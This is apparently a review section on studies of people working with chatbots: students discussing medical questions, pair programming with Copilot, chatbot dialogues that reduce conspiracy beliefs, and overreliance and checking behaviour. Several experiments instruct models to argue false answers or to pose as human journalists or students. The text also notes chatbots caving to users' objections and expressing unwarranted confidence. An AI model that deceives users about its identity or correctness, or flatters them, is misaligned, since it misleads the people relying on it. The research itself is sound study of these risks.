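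In the chatbot experiment, students answered 50 four-option questions on paediatrics and could then discuss any of them with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Thirty students did so, discussing an average of about 18 questions each. The chatbot was the stronger partner in 26 of the 30 pairs. The weaker partner's score rose from 52.6% to 81.5%, but always copying the stronger partner's first answer would have raised it to 76.8%, only about five points less.

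Those points probably came from conversations in which the student knew something the chatbot had overlooked. One question was about a three-month-old girl with a fever, wheezing and low oxygen. The chatbot recommended oxygen, steroids and an inhaled drug to open the airways. The student said this was wrong and, when the chatbot prompted for a reason, explained that viral bronchiolitis needs supportive treatment. The chatbot then changed its answer to oxygen alone. In another conversation, the student gave up the correct answer and became more confident in the chatbot's wrong one.

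For the last three rows, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debated 200 questions in pairs and as a trio. In the pairs, the weaker model improved and the stronger one got worse, so that both ended at about 78% accuracy. This suggests that having two chatbots debate a question may work no better than asking the better one. But Sheffer and colleagues tested only one debate format, with six messages, and the models date from 2025.

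### How much a partner could add

A partner who knows less overall can still help by being right where the stronger partner is unsure. Sheffer and colleagues measure this with what they call Potential Conversation Synergy (PCS). They sort the questions by the stronger partner's confidence and check, at each level, which partner was right more often before the discussion. PCS is the accuracy the stronger partner would gain by taking the weaker partner's answer at every level where the weaker partner did better:

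PCS = 100 × Σ (n_c / N) × max(0, a_P(c) − a_R(c))

Here N is the total number of questions, and n_c is the number on which the stronger partner had confidence level c. At that level, a_R(c) is the share the stronger partner got right and a_P(c) is the share the weaker partner got right. The sum runs over all confidence levels.

Students rated their own confidence. The researchers estimated the chatbot's confidence by asking it the same question ten more times, with the options in a different order, and counting how often it chose the answer it had given in the conversation.

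The student–chatbot pairs discussed 561 questions, counting a question once for each student who discussed it. On 106 of them the stronger partner had low confidence, which for the chatbot meant repeating its answer at most four times out of ten. On these questions the stronger partner was right 24.5% of the time, about as often as someone guessing among four options, and the weaker partner was right 67.0% of the time. Switching to the weaker partner's answer on these questions would raise accuracy by (106 / 561) × (67.0 − 24.5), or about 8 percentage points. Switching at higher confidence levels would add nothing to this gain.

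The pairs of models had a PCS of zero because the weaker model did not do better than the stronger one at any confidence level. For the student trios, Sheffer and colleagues used a version of PCS that compares a lone dissenter with the other two, which gave 2.9 points. The trios' majority answers improved by more than this, 6.9 points. PCS measures only the gains from choosing between first answers according to confidence, while people who talk can also explain their reasons and combine their partial knowledge.

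PCS distinguishes the settings fairly well but is a weak predictor of how much a particular group will gain. Across 56 pairs and trios, using it to predict the gain reduced the squared error by only 9%. Sheffer and colleagues measured the differences between people's and models' knowledge but didn't deliberately vary them, so they can't show that these differences caused the gains.

Students in the experiment couldn't see the chatbot's confidence, but its behaviour gave them a clue. When the partners disagreed, the stronger one, usually the chatbot, switched to the other's answer in 47.7% of low-confidence cases and 8.9% of high-confidence ones. Users can get a better indication by asking a question several times in new conversations, as the researchers did. If the answer keeps changing, that is a reason not to rely on it. An answer that stays the same can still be wrong, as it was for the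 student who gave up the correct one.

### What the student experiments can't settle

The trios' 85.2% and the chatbot pairs' 81.5% come from different tests, so the trios' higher score isn't evidence that people make better partners. The trios answered two-option questions on internal medicine, where guessing would have scored 50%, while the pairs answered four-option questions on paediatrics, where guessing would have scored 25%. No student was randomly assigned to discuss the same question with either a person or a chatbot.

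The students also chose what to discuss with the chatbot, and they mostly chose questions they found hard. Before the discussion, they had answered 53.7% of these correctly, compared with 89.7% of the questions on which the chatbot never gave an answer. Hard questions leave more room for improvement, so the figures don't apply to everything a student might ask.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the discussion itself contributed. In 774 cases, a student saw the chatbot's answer but didn't discuss it in a way that met the researchers' criteria. The students' accuracy in these cases still rose from 76.7% to 90.8%. The chatbot's answers were right 90.1% of the time, so students could have got this result by adopting nearly every answer they saw. These cases can't be compared directly with the discussed ones, because the researchers didn't assign them at random. A better test would show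 some students only the answer and let others discuss it. Even then, a student who had copied the answer might understand less than one who had argued about it, and the researchers didn't measure what the students remembered later.

GPT-4 Turbo was an old model by late 2026, and a newer one would make fewer mistakes for students to correct. If a chatbot answered 97% of the questions correctly, discussion could raise its score by at most three percentage points. The students could still improve a lot, but mostly by accepting its answers. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that people working with AI often do no better than the stronger of the two would alone, and they cite studies in which doctors working with a model did no better than the model alone.

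### Programmers with a colleague or with Copilot

In pair programming, two programmers share a computer and discuss the code as they write it. Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, compared this with using GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. They randomly assigned 19 computer science students, 12 to work in pairs and seven to work alone with Copilot. Everyone had 45 minutes to fill in missing parts of a password manager written in Python.

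The researchers recorded what the students said and asked those using Copilot to think aloud. They then looked for episodes in which someone tried to fill a gap in their knowledge and classified how each one ended. An episode ended in "assimilation" if the person understood the explanation, and in "trust" if they accepted a contribution without fully understanding it, as in "If Copilot says so, it'll be right."

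Episodes with Copilot were more than twice as likely to end in trust as episodes with a human partner. The human pairs had more episodes, an average of 35 per session compared with 18 with Copilot, and talked about a wider range of topics. But about one in eight of their episodes ended because they got distracted by something unrelated, which almost never happened with Copilot.

Students sometimes learned things from Copilot that they hadn't asked about, as people do from a good colleague. Most of them didn't know the database library in the task and forgot the command that saves changes. Copilot often suggested the command in one function, and the students then realised that they needed it in the others too.

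These results come from only 13 sessions with an early version of Copilot. Students could not chat with it naturally and mostly waited for its suggestions, so the comparison is better evidence about accepting suggestions than about conversation. One person classified most of the recordings, although four others checked a sample. Listeners can also tell more easily whether someone has understood when that person has to answer a partner than when they are thinking aloud alone. Welter and colleagues studied how people accepted suggestions, not whether the suggestions were correct. Accepting a correct line of code without examining it does no immediate harm, though the programmer may struggle to fix it later.

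### Whether the messenger or the facts change minds

The programmers received help with a task, whereas someone who believes in a conspiracy theory has to accept that they are wrong. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence suited to what each person had said. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Many researchers had thought that evidence had little effect on such people.

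The chatbot may have succeeded because it used better facts than earlier attempts did, or because it wasn't a person. In Nautilus' *Conspiracy theorists can be deprogrammed*, the psychologist Annie Duke suspected that talking to a machine "didn't trigger identity in the same way" and so left people more open-minded. If she is right, a human expert with the same facts would do worse.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people talk with GPT-4o, telling some that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. They also varied whether it wrote in a more human style. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and belief in other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5 points. Neither what participants were told nor the writing style made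 a significant difference.

The researchers never said outright that the expert was human. In later comments, 45% of the people in the expert group clearly described their partner as human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. The expert group had more dropouts than the AI group, but the result also held when the researchers assumed that none of the dropouts had changed their minds.

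In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. Belief still fell when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate it, and when the AI offered information without trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence, which is strong evidence that the facts are necessary. But every participant talked to an AI, so the experiment can't show whether a person would have done better with the same facts.

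A newer experiment found that a chatbot can be more persuasive when people think it is human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 people in the US and the UK who believed a conspiracy theory and had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. Some discussed a theory about COVID-19 with Claude Sonnet 4, labelled as an AI. Others had the same kind of discussion with the same model, but the researchers told them it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and used delayed replies and spelling mistakes to make this believable. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human one. It barely changed in a control group that talked about the fire department.

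Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to work better, for much the same reason as Duke. Instead, participants saw the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves. The researchers suggest as possible explanations that health matters more to people personally than most conspiracy theories do, and that people had become warier of chatbots since Boissin's experiment. They removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the more trusting participants in the human-label group and made the difference look larger. However, those removed were similar to those who stayed in age, education and initial belief.

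The results of both label experiments are consistent with the view that people are persuaded mostly by the evidence, and that who or what presents it affects how readily they accept it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* supports this view, since people warned that the model was politically biased found it less persuasive. How people weigh advice from humans and AI more generally is a separate question.

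Conversation also seems to change beliefs more than written facts alone do. After the assassination attempt on Donald Trump in July 2024, some Democrats thought it was staged and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 US adults in the following days. A five-turn conversation with a model reduced these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with a control group who either read a fixed fact sheet or chatted about something irrelevant. Like the writing Plato complained about, a fact sheet can't respond to the particular detail that convinced someone.

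These dialogues may be the strongest case for replacing a person with a chatbot, because few people could produce so much relevant evidence on the spot, let alone stay calm while doing it. But the researchers had instructed the models to argue against the participants, and an ordinary chatbot may agree more with someone who brings it the same theory. Ballot and colleagues also warn that others could use the same persuasive ability to manipulate people.

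### Strangers in a single session

Boissin's "expert" and Ballot's "journalist" were both chatbots. Their experiments show what happens when people believe they are talking to a human, but not what a human would have said or what difference it makes to know the person. A family doctor who has treated a patient for ten years may know why the patient distrusts vaccines and may have earned enough trust that the patient listens. A brother with the same facts may fail to persuade the patient because of an old quarrel. Welter and colleagues excluded such relationships from their study to isolate the effect of the tool.

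The students also had little time to develop reputations. If one student in a trio confidently misled the other two, they could finish the session without finding out. Colleagues on a hospital ward would learn within a few months whose confidence to discount, which would give each of them a reason to be more careful. The benefit measured among students may therefore understate the benefit of discussion for people who work together regularly. It may also overstate it, because people who have to see each other the next day sometimes keep quiet when they disagree.

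None of the experiments tracked what happened when an argument later turned out to be wrong. Costello and colleagues contacted their participants again after two months, but to measure their beliefs. A colleague who later realises that they explained something badly can correct it without being asked, whereas a chatbot usually corrects a mistake only if the user suspects it and returns to ask. To find out how much this difference matters, researchers would have to follow colleagues and chatbot users for months, long enough to observe at least a few mistakes.

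## Whether users' trust follows the chatbot's accuracy

People who use the same chatbot every day could learn its weaknesses, as colleagues learn each other's, but only if they find out when it was wrong. Several experiments published in 2026 gave people AI advice of known accuracy and recorded how often they followed it.

### Two ways of relying badly

Researchers measure overreliance as the share of a chatbot's incorrect answers that users accept, and underreliance as the share of its correct answers that they reject. They need both figures because a user who accepts 80% of a chatbot's answers may be rejecting the incorrect ones or rejecting one in five at random.

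Suppose someone asks a chatbot open questions, such as which drug causes a particular side effect, and would get 50% of them right alone. When they reject the chatbot's answer, they use their own. For simplicity, assume that their own answer is equally likely to be right whether or not the chatbot's was. Let q be the share of questions the chatbot gets right, a the share of its right answers that the user accepts, and w the share of its wrong answers that the user accepts. Then

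user's accuracy = q × a + 0.5 × [q × (1 − a) + (1 − q) × (1 − w)]

Overreliance is the share of a chatbot's wrong answers that a user accepts, and underreliance is the share of its right answers that the user rejects. Suppose a user accepts 80% of the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong, and answers the other 20% of questions themselves, getting half of them right. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, they would score 82%, with 72 points from the chatbot's answers and 10 from their own. With a chatbot that is right 60% of the time, they would score 58% (48 + 10). A user who accepted every right answer, rejected every wrong one and got half of the rejected questions right themselves would score 95% with the first chatbot and 80% with the second.

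| User | Chatbot right 90% | Chatbot right 60% | Chatbot right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accepts 80% of answers, right or wrong | 82% | 58% | 42% |
| Accepts every answer | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Always tells right from wrong | 95% | 80% | 70% |

Accepting 80% of answers at random is never the best policy in this table. A user who can't tell good answers from bad ones should accept every answer if the chatbot is more accurate than they are, and none if it is less accurate. To choose between these policies, they only need to know how often the chatbot is right overall. To match the bottom row, they would also have to spot which answers are wrong, and people can have either ability without the other.

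### Learning from an adviser's record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how accurate an AI adviser is. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to say whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size.

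Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, which established the adviser's track record, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one did each half of the time. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers. Participants given feedback saw the correct answer after each conversation.

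In the first three experiments, the participants were students at an American university and the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The fifth question in Experiments 1 and 2 was one the participant felt unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so switching meant giving up a correct answer. Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation. The table gives the share who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

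| Experiment | Feedback | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, hint only | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, hint only | No | 19% | – | 16% |

People learned to discount a bad adviser only when they received feedback. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The unhelpful adviser's lead of 48% to 38% in Experiment 3 is small enough to be due to chance.

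Even with feedback, 61% of the unsure participants in Experiment 1 still switched to the unhelpful adviser's answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, since they had little confidence in their first answers, so the adviser still had some influence after four of its errors had been exposed. The same participants rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, which suggests that their reliance on it had fallen less than their trust in it.

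Most people followed the adviser from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to defer more as it proved reliable. Feedback mainly reduced reliance on bad advisers and did little to increase reliance on good ones.

In Experiment 3, conversation with the adviser persuaded 42% of participants on the fifth question, while a bare hint persuaded 17%. The adviser's track record made a similar difference in both cases. People may simply have learned whether the adviser's choice was likely to be right or wrong, and the arguments may have made that choice more persuasive regardless of the record.

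Participants without feedback resisted some false claims. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first four questions of Experiment 3, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time if it argued for the wrong one. They kept many of their correct answers but didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Their ability to spot wrong answers depended on their confidence. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true claims were more persuasive than false ones by about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% sure of their own answer, but by only about one point among people who were 50% sure. People usually ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, which is when they are least able to tell true claims from false ones. Even when participants were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers were wrong.

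These figures are not estimates of how often ordinary chatbots mislead people, because the researchers told the models which answer to argue for and allowed them to make false statements. Ordinary chatbots make mistakes without being told to, and they often back down when a user objects, as Kim and Khashabi found. The models in this study gave up their position in only 4% of conversations, so users who object to an ordinary chatbot's wrong answer may find it easier to keep their own. The participants also earned nothing extra for being right and had only five short conversations in one session. The comparison between feedback and no feedback is more reliable because Experiment 3 randomly assigned people to the two conditions.

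### AI advisers and human advisers

The participants in Experiment 4 were American adults recruited online. Some played the adviser and others talked to GPT-5, and everyone who received advice also got feedback. Participants ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. Both figures include questions on which the participant and adviser agreed from the start. When they disagreed on the first question, before the adviser had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of participants and the human advisers persuaded 50%.

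A good record also increased people's reliance on the AI more than their reliance on human advisers. On the last question, 90% of participants switched to the AI's answer when it had always been right, compared with 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was an AI or a human. Nearly all the people who talked to the AI recognised it, but those who talked to a human were almost evenly split over which it was. Their guesses made no clear difference to whether they switched, so the result doesn't show that people prefer a machine's word to a person's.

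The human advisers were also laypeople who had just answered the same questions, and about half of the time they had to argue against their own answer. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One said that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Even if feedback confirmed that such an adviser had picked the right answer, a listener would have good reason not to be impressed. A pharmacist who can explain why a dose is safe would presumably gain more trust from a good record.

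Human advisers were least persuasive when they had to argue for a wrong answer after answering the question correctly themselves, winning over only 26% of the people who disagreed with them. Many people seem to be bad at arguing for something they believe is false, which gives their listeners some protection. AI advisers' persuasiveness fell much less when they argued for a false answer. On the last question, they persuaded 63%, compared with 78% for a true answer.

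Earlier studies found that people can learn how good a human adviser is without any feedback. Jones and colleagues discuss a 2000 experiment in which the psychologists Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to guess the years of historical events and gave them an adviser's estimates. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 obviously knows little, while an estimate of 1778 is close enough to suggest some knowledge. A question with two options gives no such clue, because the wrong answer looks as plausible as the right one.

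Agreement is another clue to an adviser's accuracy. In 2021, Pescetelli and Yeung found that people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works as long as their own answers are mostly right. Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue by choosing questions so that participants had been wrong on half of the first four and the adviser disagreed with them on half. The difference from the earlier studies may therefore come from the task as much as from the AI. Outside the laboratory, users can get some of this clue back by asking a chatbot about a subject they know well, but they learn less about its accuracy on other subjects. A nurse, for example, would learn more about its medical answers than about its tax answers.

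### Following a chatbot into a tempting mistake

Participants in Jones's experiments had to talk to the adviser, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people choose whether to consult a chatbot. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say 10.

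In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot on each one. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to the others. People consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

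People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to one got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty, counting questions on which they didn't consult it. Their confidence in their answers averaged 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without a chatbot, and wasn't reliably lower among those who happened to get faulty answers more often.

The 79.8% makes the harm look larger than it was, because many who followed a faulty answer would have made the same mistake without help. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm from access to a faulty chatbot.

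Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of their own judgement. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone deliberately hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but stays in charge. Pooling the three experiments, they classify what happened when people consulted a faulty chatbot:

- In 73.2% of cases, people gave the chatbot's wrong answer.
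- In 19.7%, they rejected it and answered correctly.
- In 7.1%, they rejected it but still got the question wrong.

People who rejected a faulty answer were right about 73% of the time, far more often than people working alone. The worked example above assumes that users who reject an answer are no more likely than others to know a better one. But people often reject an answer because they have already found the right one, so the example somewhat underestimates how often people are right when they overrule a chatbot.

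The classification is based on people's answers and doesn't measure how hard they thought, so someone who worked through the bat-and-ball problem, got the wrong answer of 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. Participants who reported more trust in AI followed more of the faulty answers, and those who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer, which fits the idea that scrutiny matters.

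Shaw and Nave also propose that AI has become a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both work, reports their view that this "System 3" is now as influential as the other two. The experiments don't establish that. No participant received the same wrong answers from a person, so the results can't distinguish a new kind of thinking from ordinary deference to a confident adviser.

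### Giving up on "I don't know"

In both sets of experiments, every participant had to give an answer. Outside the laboratory, people can also suspend judgement when they don't know enough to answer. A parent who isn't sure about a child's dose can wait until the pharmacy opens before giving the medicine.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people recruited online. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model is then likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

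In the first experiment, people who could ask the AI declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people who had no AI. A repeat with recorded AI answers gave a similar result. In the later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Experiments 4 and 5, they saw a reminder of this rule before every question. Experiment 5 also displayed the AI's answer automatically.

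| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only Experiment 3 measured confidence. With no money at stake, people's confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, although those with AI were right about a third as often as those without. Asking people to rate their confidence may have encouraged them to guess, since fewer declined to answer than in the other experiments.

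People who could consult the AI answered more questions but gave fewer correct answers, so some of them must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. Marcoccia and colleagues find this striking because people usually give advice too little weight, typically moving their own estimate only about a third of the way towards an adviser's.

In Experiment 4, participants with money at stake said "I don't know" less often when they had AI, and they lost more money. Those without AI got 27% of questions right and 32% wrong, which works out to an average loss of about 3 cents over six questions. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, an average loss of about 36 cents. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

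All the questions were about film trivia, and the advice was almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If people do, it would often be harmless, because they would have good answers to give.

### When deferring is reasonable

Following a source that is usually right is sensible, even though it sometimes leads to errors. In the worked example, a person who is right half the time and accepts everything from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time scores 90%. Their overreliance is 100%, but they do much better than the 50% they would score alone. A high rate of overreliance therefore doesn't by itself show that someone is behaving foolishly.

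Shaw and Nave's own figures support this. In their first experiment, people with a chatbot that was wrong on about half of the questions averaged roughly 51%, slightly better than the 46% of people without one. If the people with a chatbot had consulted and followed it equally often whatever its accuracy, one that got more than about 36% of the questions right would have improved their scores. Without hidden instructions, a good chatbot in 2026 would get nearly all of these questions right, so the participants' habit of consulting and following it would serve them well outside the laboratory, at least on questions like these.

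A chatbot has to be more accurate to help people who try harder. In the third experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. On the one question they had to answer without AI, 64.2% of them were correct. By the same calculation, a chatbot would have had to be right about 53% of the time to help this group.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants in their study could not have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was almost always wrong. That shows that deferring led to wrong answers, but not that it was unreasonable, since participants had no way of knowing how often the AI was wrong. When the researchers tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the question about Monica's vehicle but often answered the others correctly. A participant who was used to chatbots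 like those had some reason to expect a correct answer. It is harder to defend participants who remembered the colour of a uniform but abandoned their answer because the AI named a different colour.

The case for deferring also depends on users knowing roughly how accurate the chatbot is on the subject at hand, and being able to correct their estimate when it is wrong. A user who has had years of good answers about history and cooking may expect equally good ones about painkillers, on which the models in Kousar and colleagues' test did poorly. Jones's participants without feedback kept following an adviser that had been wrong every time, so users may keep such an expectation even after many wrong answers. A user who takes medicine on a chatbot's advice and comes to no harm also won't find out whether the dose was right.

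Some people trust AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on how people judge their own ability when they use AI, includes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overrated themselves tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while wrong advice was more likely to mislead the novices. A warning to trust AI less could help the novices but lead the experienced radiologists to reject more correct advice.

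People can do well with AI and still misjudge their own performance. Koch describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems like those used in American law school admissions. In the first, participants using a language model scored about three points higher than people normally do without one, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. The weakest performers usually overrate themselves most, but with AI this pattern weakened or disappeared, so people's skill was less useful for predicting how far off their self-assessment would be.

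### Feedback and incentives

Feedback is the best-supported remedy, but users never get any for many of the questions they ask chatbots. Jones and colleagues point out that the outcome of financial, dietary or career advice may arrive late and have many causes, and that a dispute between two people may never have a settled answer. Programmers, by contrast, get feedback within seconds when code doesn't run. Users can create some feedback by comparing answers with outside sources.

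Money made people somewhat more careful. When Marcoccia's participants had money at stake and were reminded of it before each question, they asked the AI for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They also declined to answer more often, but still far less often than people without AI, as the table shows. Money raised the share of declined questions by a similar, small amount in both groups, although Marcoccia and colleagues had expected it to have less effect on people with AI.

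In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each question they answered correctly, and also got immediate feedback. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty chatbot answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed 92.2% of the correct ones, compared with 87.6%. So they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than more suspicious of all answers. But they still followed more than half of the faulty answers, and because they got the payment and the feedback together, the separate effect of each is unknown.

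Both remedies are easy to provide in an experiment but would be hard for a chatbot company, which can't pay users to be right and usually doesn't know the correct answer. An employer or a teacher can do more, for example by marking a sample of AI-assisted work and returning it quickly.

### Stated uncertainty

Companies can more easily have a chatbot state how sure it is. Users could then follow the confident answers and question the rest, much as the pharmacy assistant could with a colleague who hesitates. This works only if the chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

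Chatbots' stated confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes earlier research in which English-language models were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty. It attributes this partly to training on human preferences, since people prefer answers that sound certain. The title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that the confidence a model reports reflects how firmly it holds to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

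Koch cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own answers followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after the AI was no longer there. Immediate feedback reduced this effect but did not remove it. In another study Koch reviews, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations can help when they show users where the model's reasoning differs from their own, because users then have something specific to examine.

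The form in which a chatbot expresses uncertainty matters as well. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe an earlier finding that people relied less on wrong answers that began with "I'm not sure, but...", while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. In their own experiment, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw it in one of three forms:

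- A bar showed the model's uncertainty about the answer as a whole.
- A diagram showed separate percentages for the main claim and for each argument for or against it.
- Red shading marked the words the model had been least sure of when it generated them.

Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, the opposite of what a warning should do. Perhaps they took the many unshaded words to be reliable. The bar and the diagram didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also made people less likely to look things up elsewhere. None of the three reliably improved accuracy.

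The experiment's design weakens it as evidence against stated uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the model's unfiltered uncertainty figures, which often stay low when the answer is wrong. Figures can't help users find errors if they don't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The questions were also so hard that people who doubted an answer may have had no better one. The experiment does show that adding detail about uncertainty won't necessarily make users more careful.

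A chatbot can also give no answer when its confidence is low. Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people respond to this by having 455 participants make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card, without feedback. About half of them got AI advice on every decision. The others saw "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions. The researchers had told them that the AI gave advice when its input was likely to help. Everyone got AI advice on the last two decisions.

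The 30% of participants who rated their own financial skill highest accepted the AI's advice on the last two decisions 38.2% of the time when it had always advised them, and 53.3% when it had sometimes withheld advice. The other participants accepted it 73.4% and 68.1% of the time, respectively, a drop that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think that people who see themselves as experts find it tiring to weigh every recommendation against their own view, and become more receptive if they have to do it less often. Sometimes withholding advice could therefore reduce underreliance, though refusing the advice in this experiment wasn't always a mistake, because each decision had two good options and the AI recommended the second if a participant had already picked the first.

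The AI's advice was always sound, and the researchers chose at random when it would withhold advice, so the advice was no better when the self-rated experts accepted more of it. If a chatbot that is often wrong sometimes withheld advice, they might well accept more of its mistakes too.

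## How often users check what a chatbot tells them

People often can't tell from an answer alone whether it is wrong, but they can compare it with another source, such as a leaflet, a website or a colleague's opinion. Checking every answer would use up much of the time a chatbot saves, so users have to decide which answers are worth checking.

### When a check is worth the effort

A check pays when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, d the share of errors that the check would catch, and c the cost of the check. The user should check when

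p × d × L > c

Suppose a user values their time at $15 an hour and needs two minutes to look something up, so a check costs 50 cents. Suppose a check also catches every error, so d is 1. The user asks a chatbot when a film came out, to settle an argument with a friend. If 5% of such answers are wrong and the user would pay a dollar to avoid the embarrassment of a mistake, a check saves 5 cents on average, so it isn't worth the 50 cents.

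The same user then asks whether a painkiller is safe with their blood thinner. The chatbot may be wrong on only 1% of such questions, but a mistake could lead to a hospital stay costing, say, $5,000. Checking this answer saves $50 on average, a hundred times its cost. Checking would remain worthwhile until the chatbot made fewer than one mistake in 10,000 answers, or one in 5,000 if the check caught only half of the mistakes. Users will therefore be able to stop checking answers about films long before answers about medicines.

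When the stakes are moderate, it matters a lot which chatbot someone uses. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search over two weeks in February 2026. They asked 2,100 questions, each with five possible answers, about that day's BBC News reports in six languages. The last column of the table applies the formula to the chatbots' error rates, again assuming a 50-cent check that catches every error.

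| Chatbot | Wrong answers | A check pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4% | $11.40 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0% | $10.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | $5.20 |
| GPT-5 | 15.0% | $3.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.0% | $1.60 |

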